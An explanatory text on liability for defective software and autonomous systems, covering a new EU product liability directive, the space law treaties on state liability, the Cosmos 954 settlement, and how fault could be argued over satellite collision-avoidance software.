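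A new EU directive holds software makers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and a court can presume a defect if the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove. Manufacturers may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The maker of a neural network might argue that no available test could have found the input that caused an accident, though better verification tools would weaken that argument.

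The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes governments responsible for their companies' activities in space and requires them to authorise and supervise those activities. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state must pay for damage its space object causes on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, even if no one was at fault. After the nuclear-powered satellite Cosmos 954 scattered debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed.

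For a collision in orbit, the state that suffered the damage has to prove fault, which the convention doesn't define. In late 2025 a Starlink satellite had to avoid another operator's satellite that had manoeuvred without warning. If the two had collided, the other operator might have argued that Starlink's software should have reacted sooner. No general international rule required that operator to announce its manoeuvre, and there was no agreed rule about which satellite had to give way.

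The convention refers to the fault of states and the people for whom they are responsible, so a claimant would have to show that people had designed, tested or supervised the software badly. Records of the software's inputs, its planned path and the warnings it received would then matter as much to courts as to engineers.
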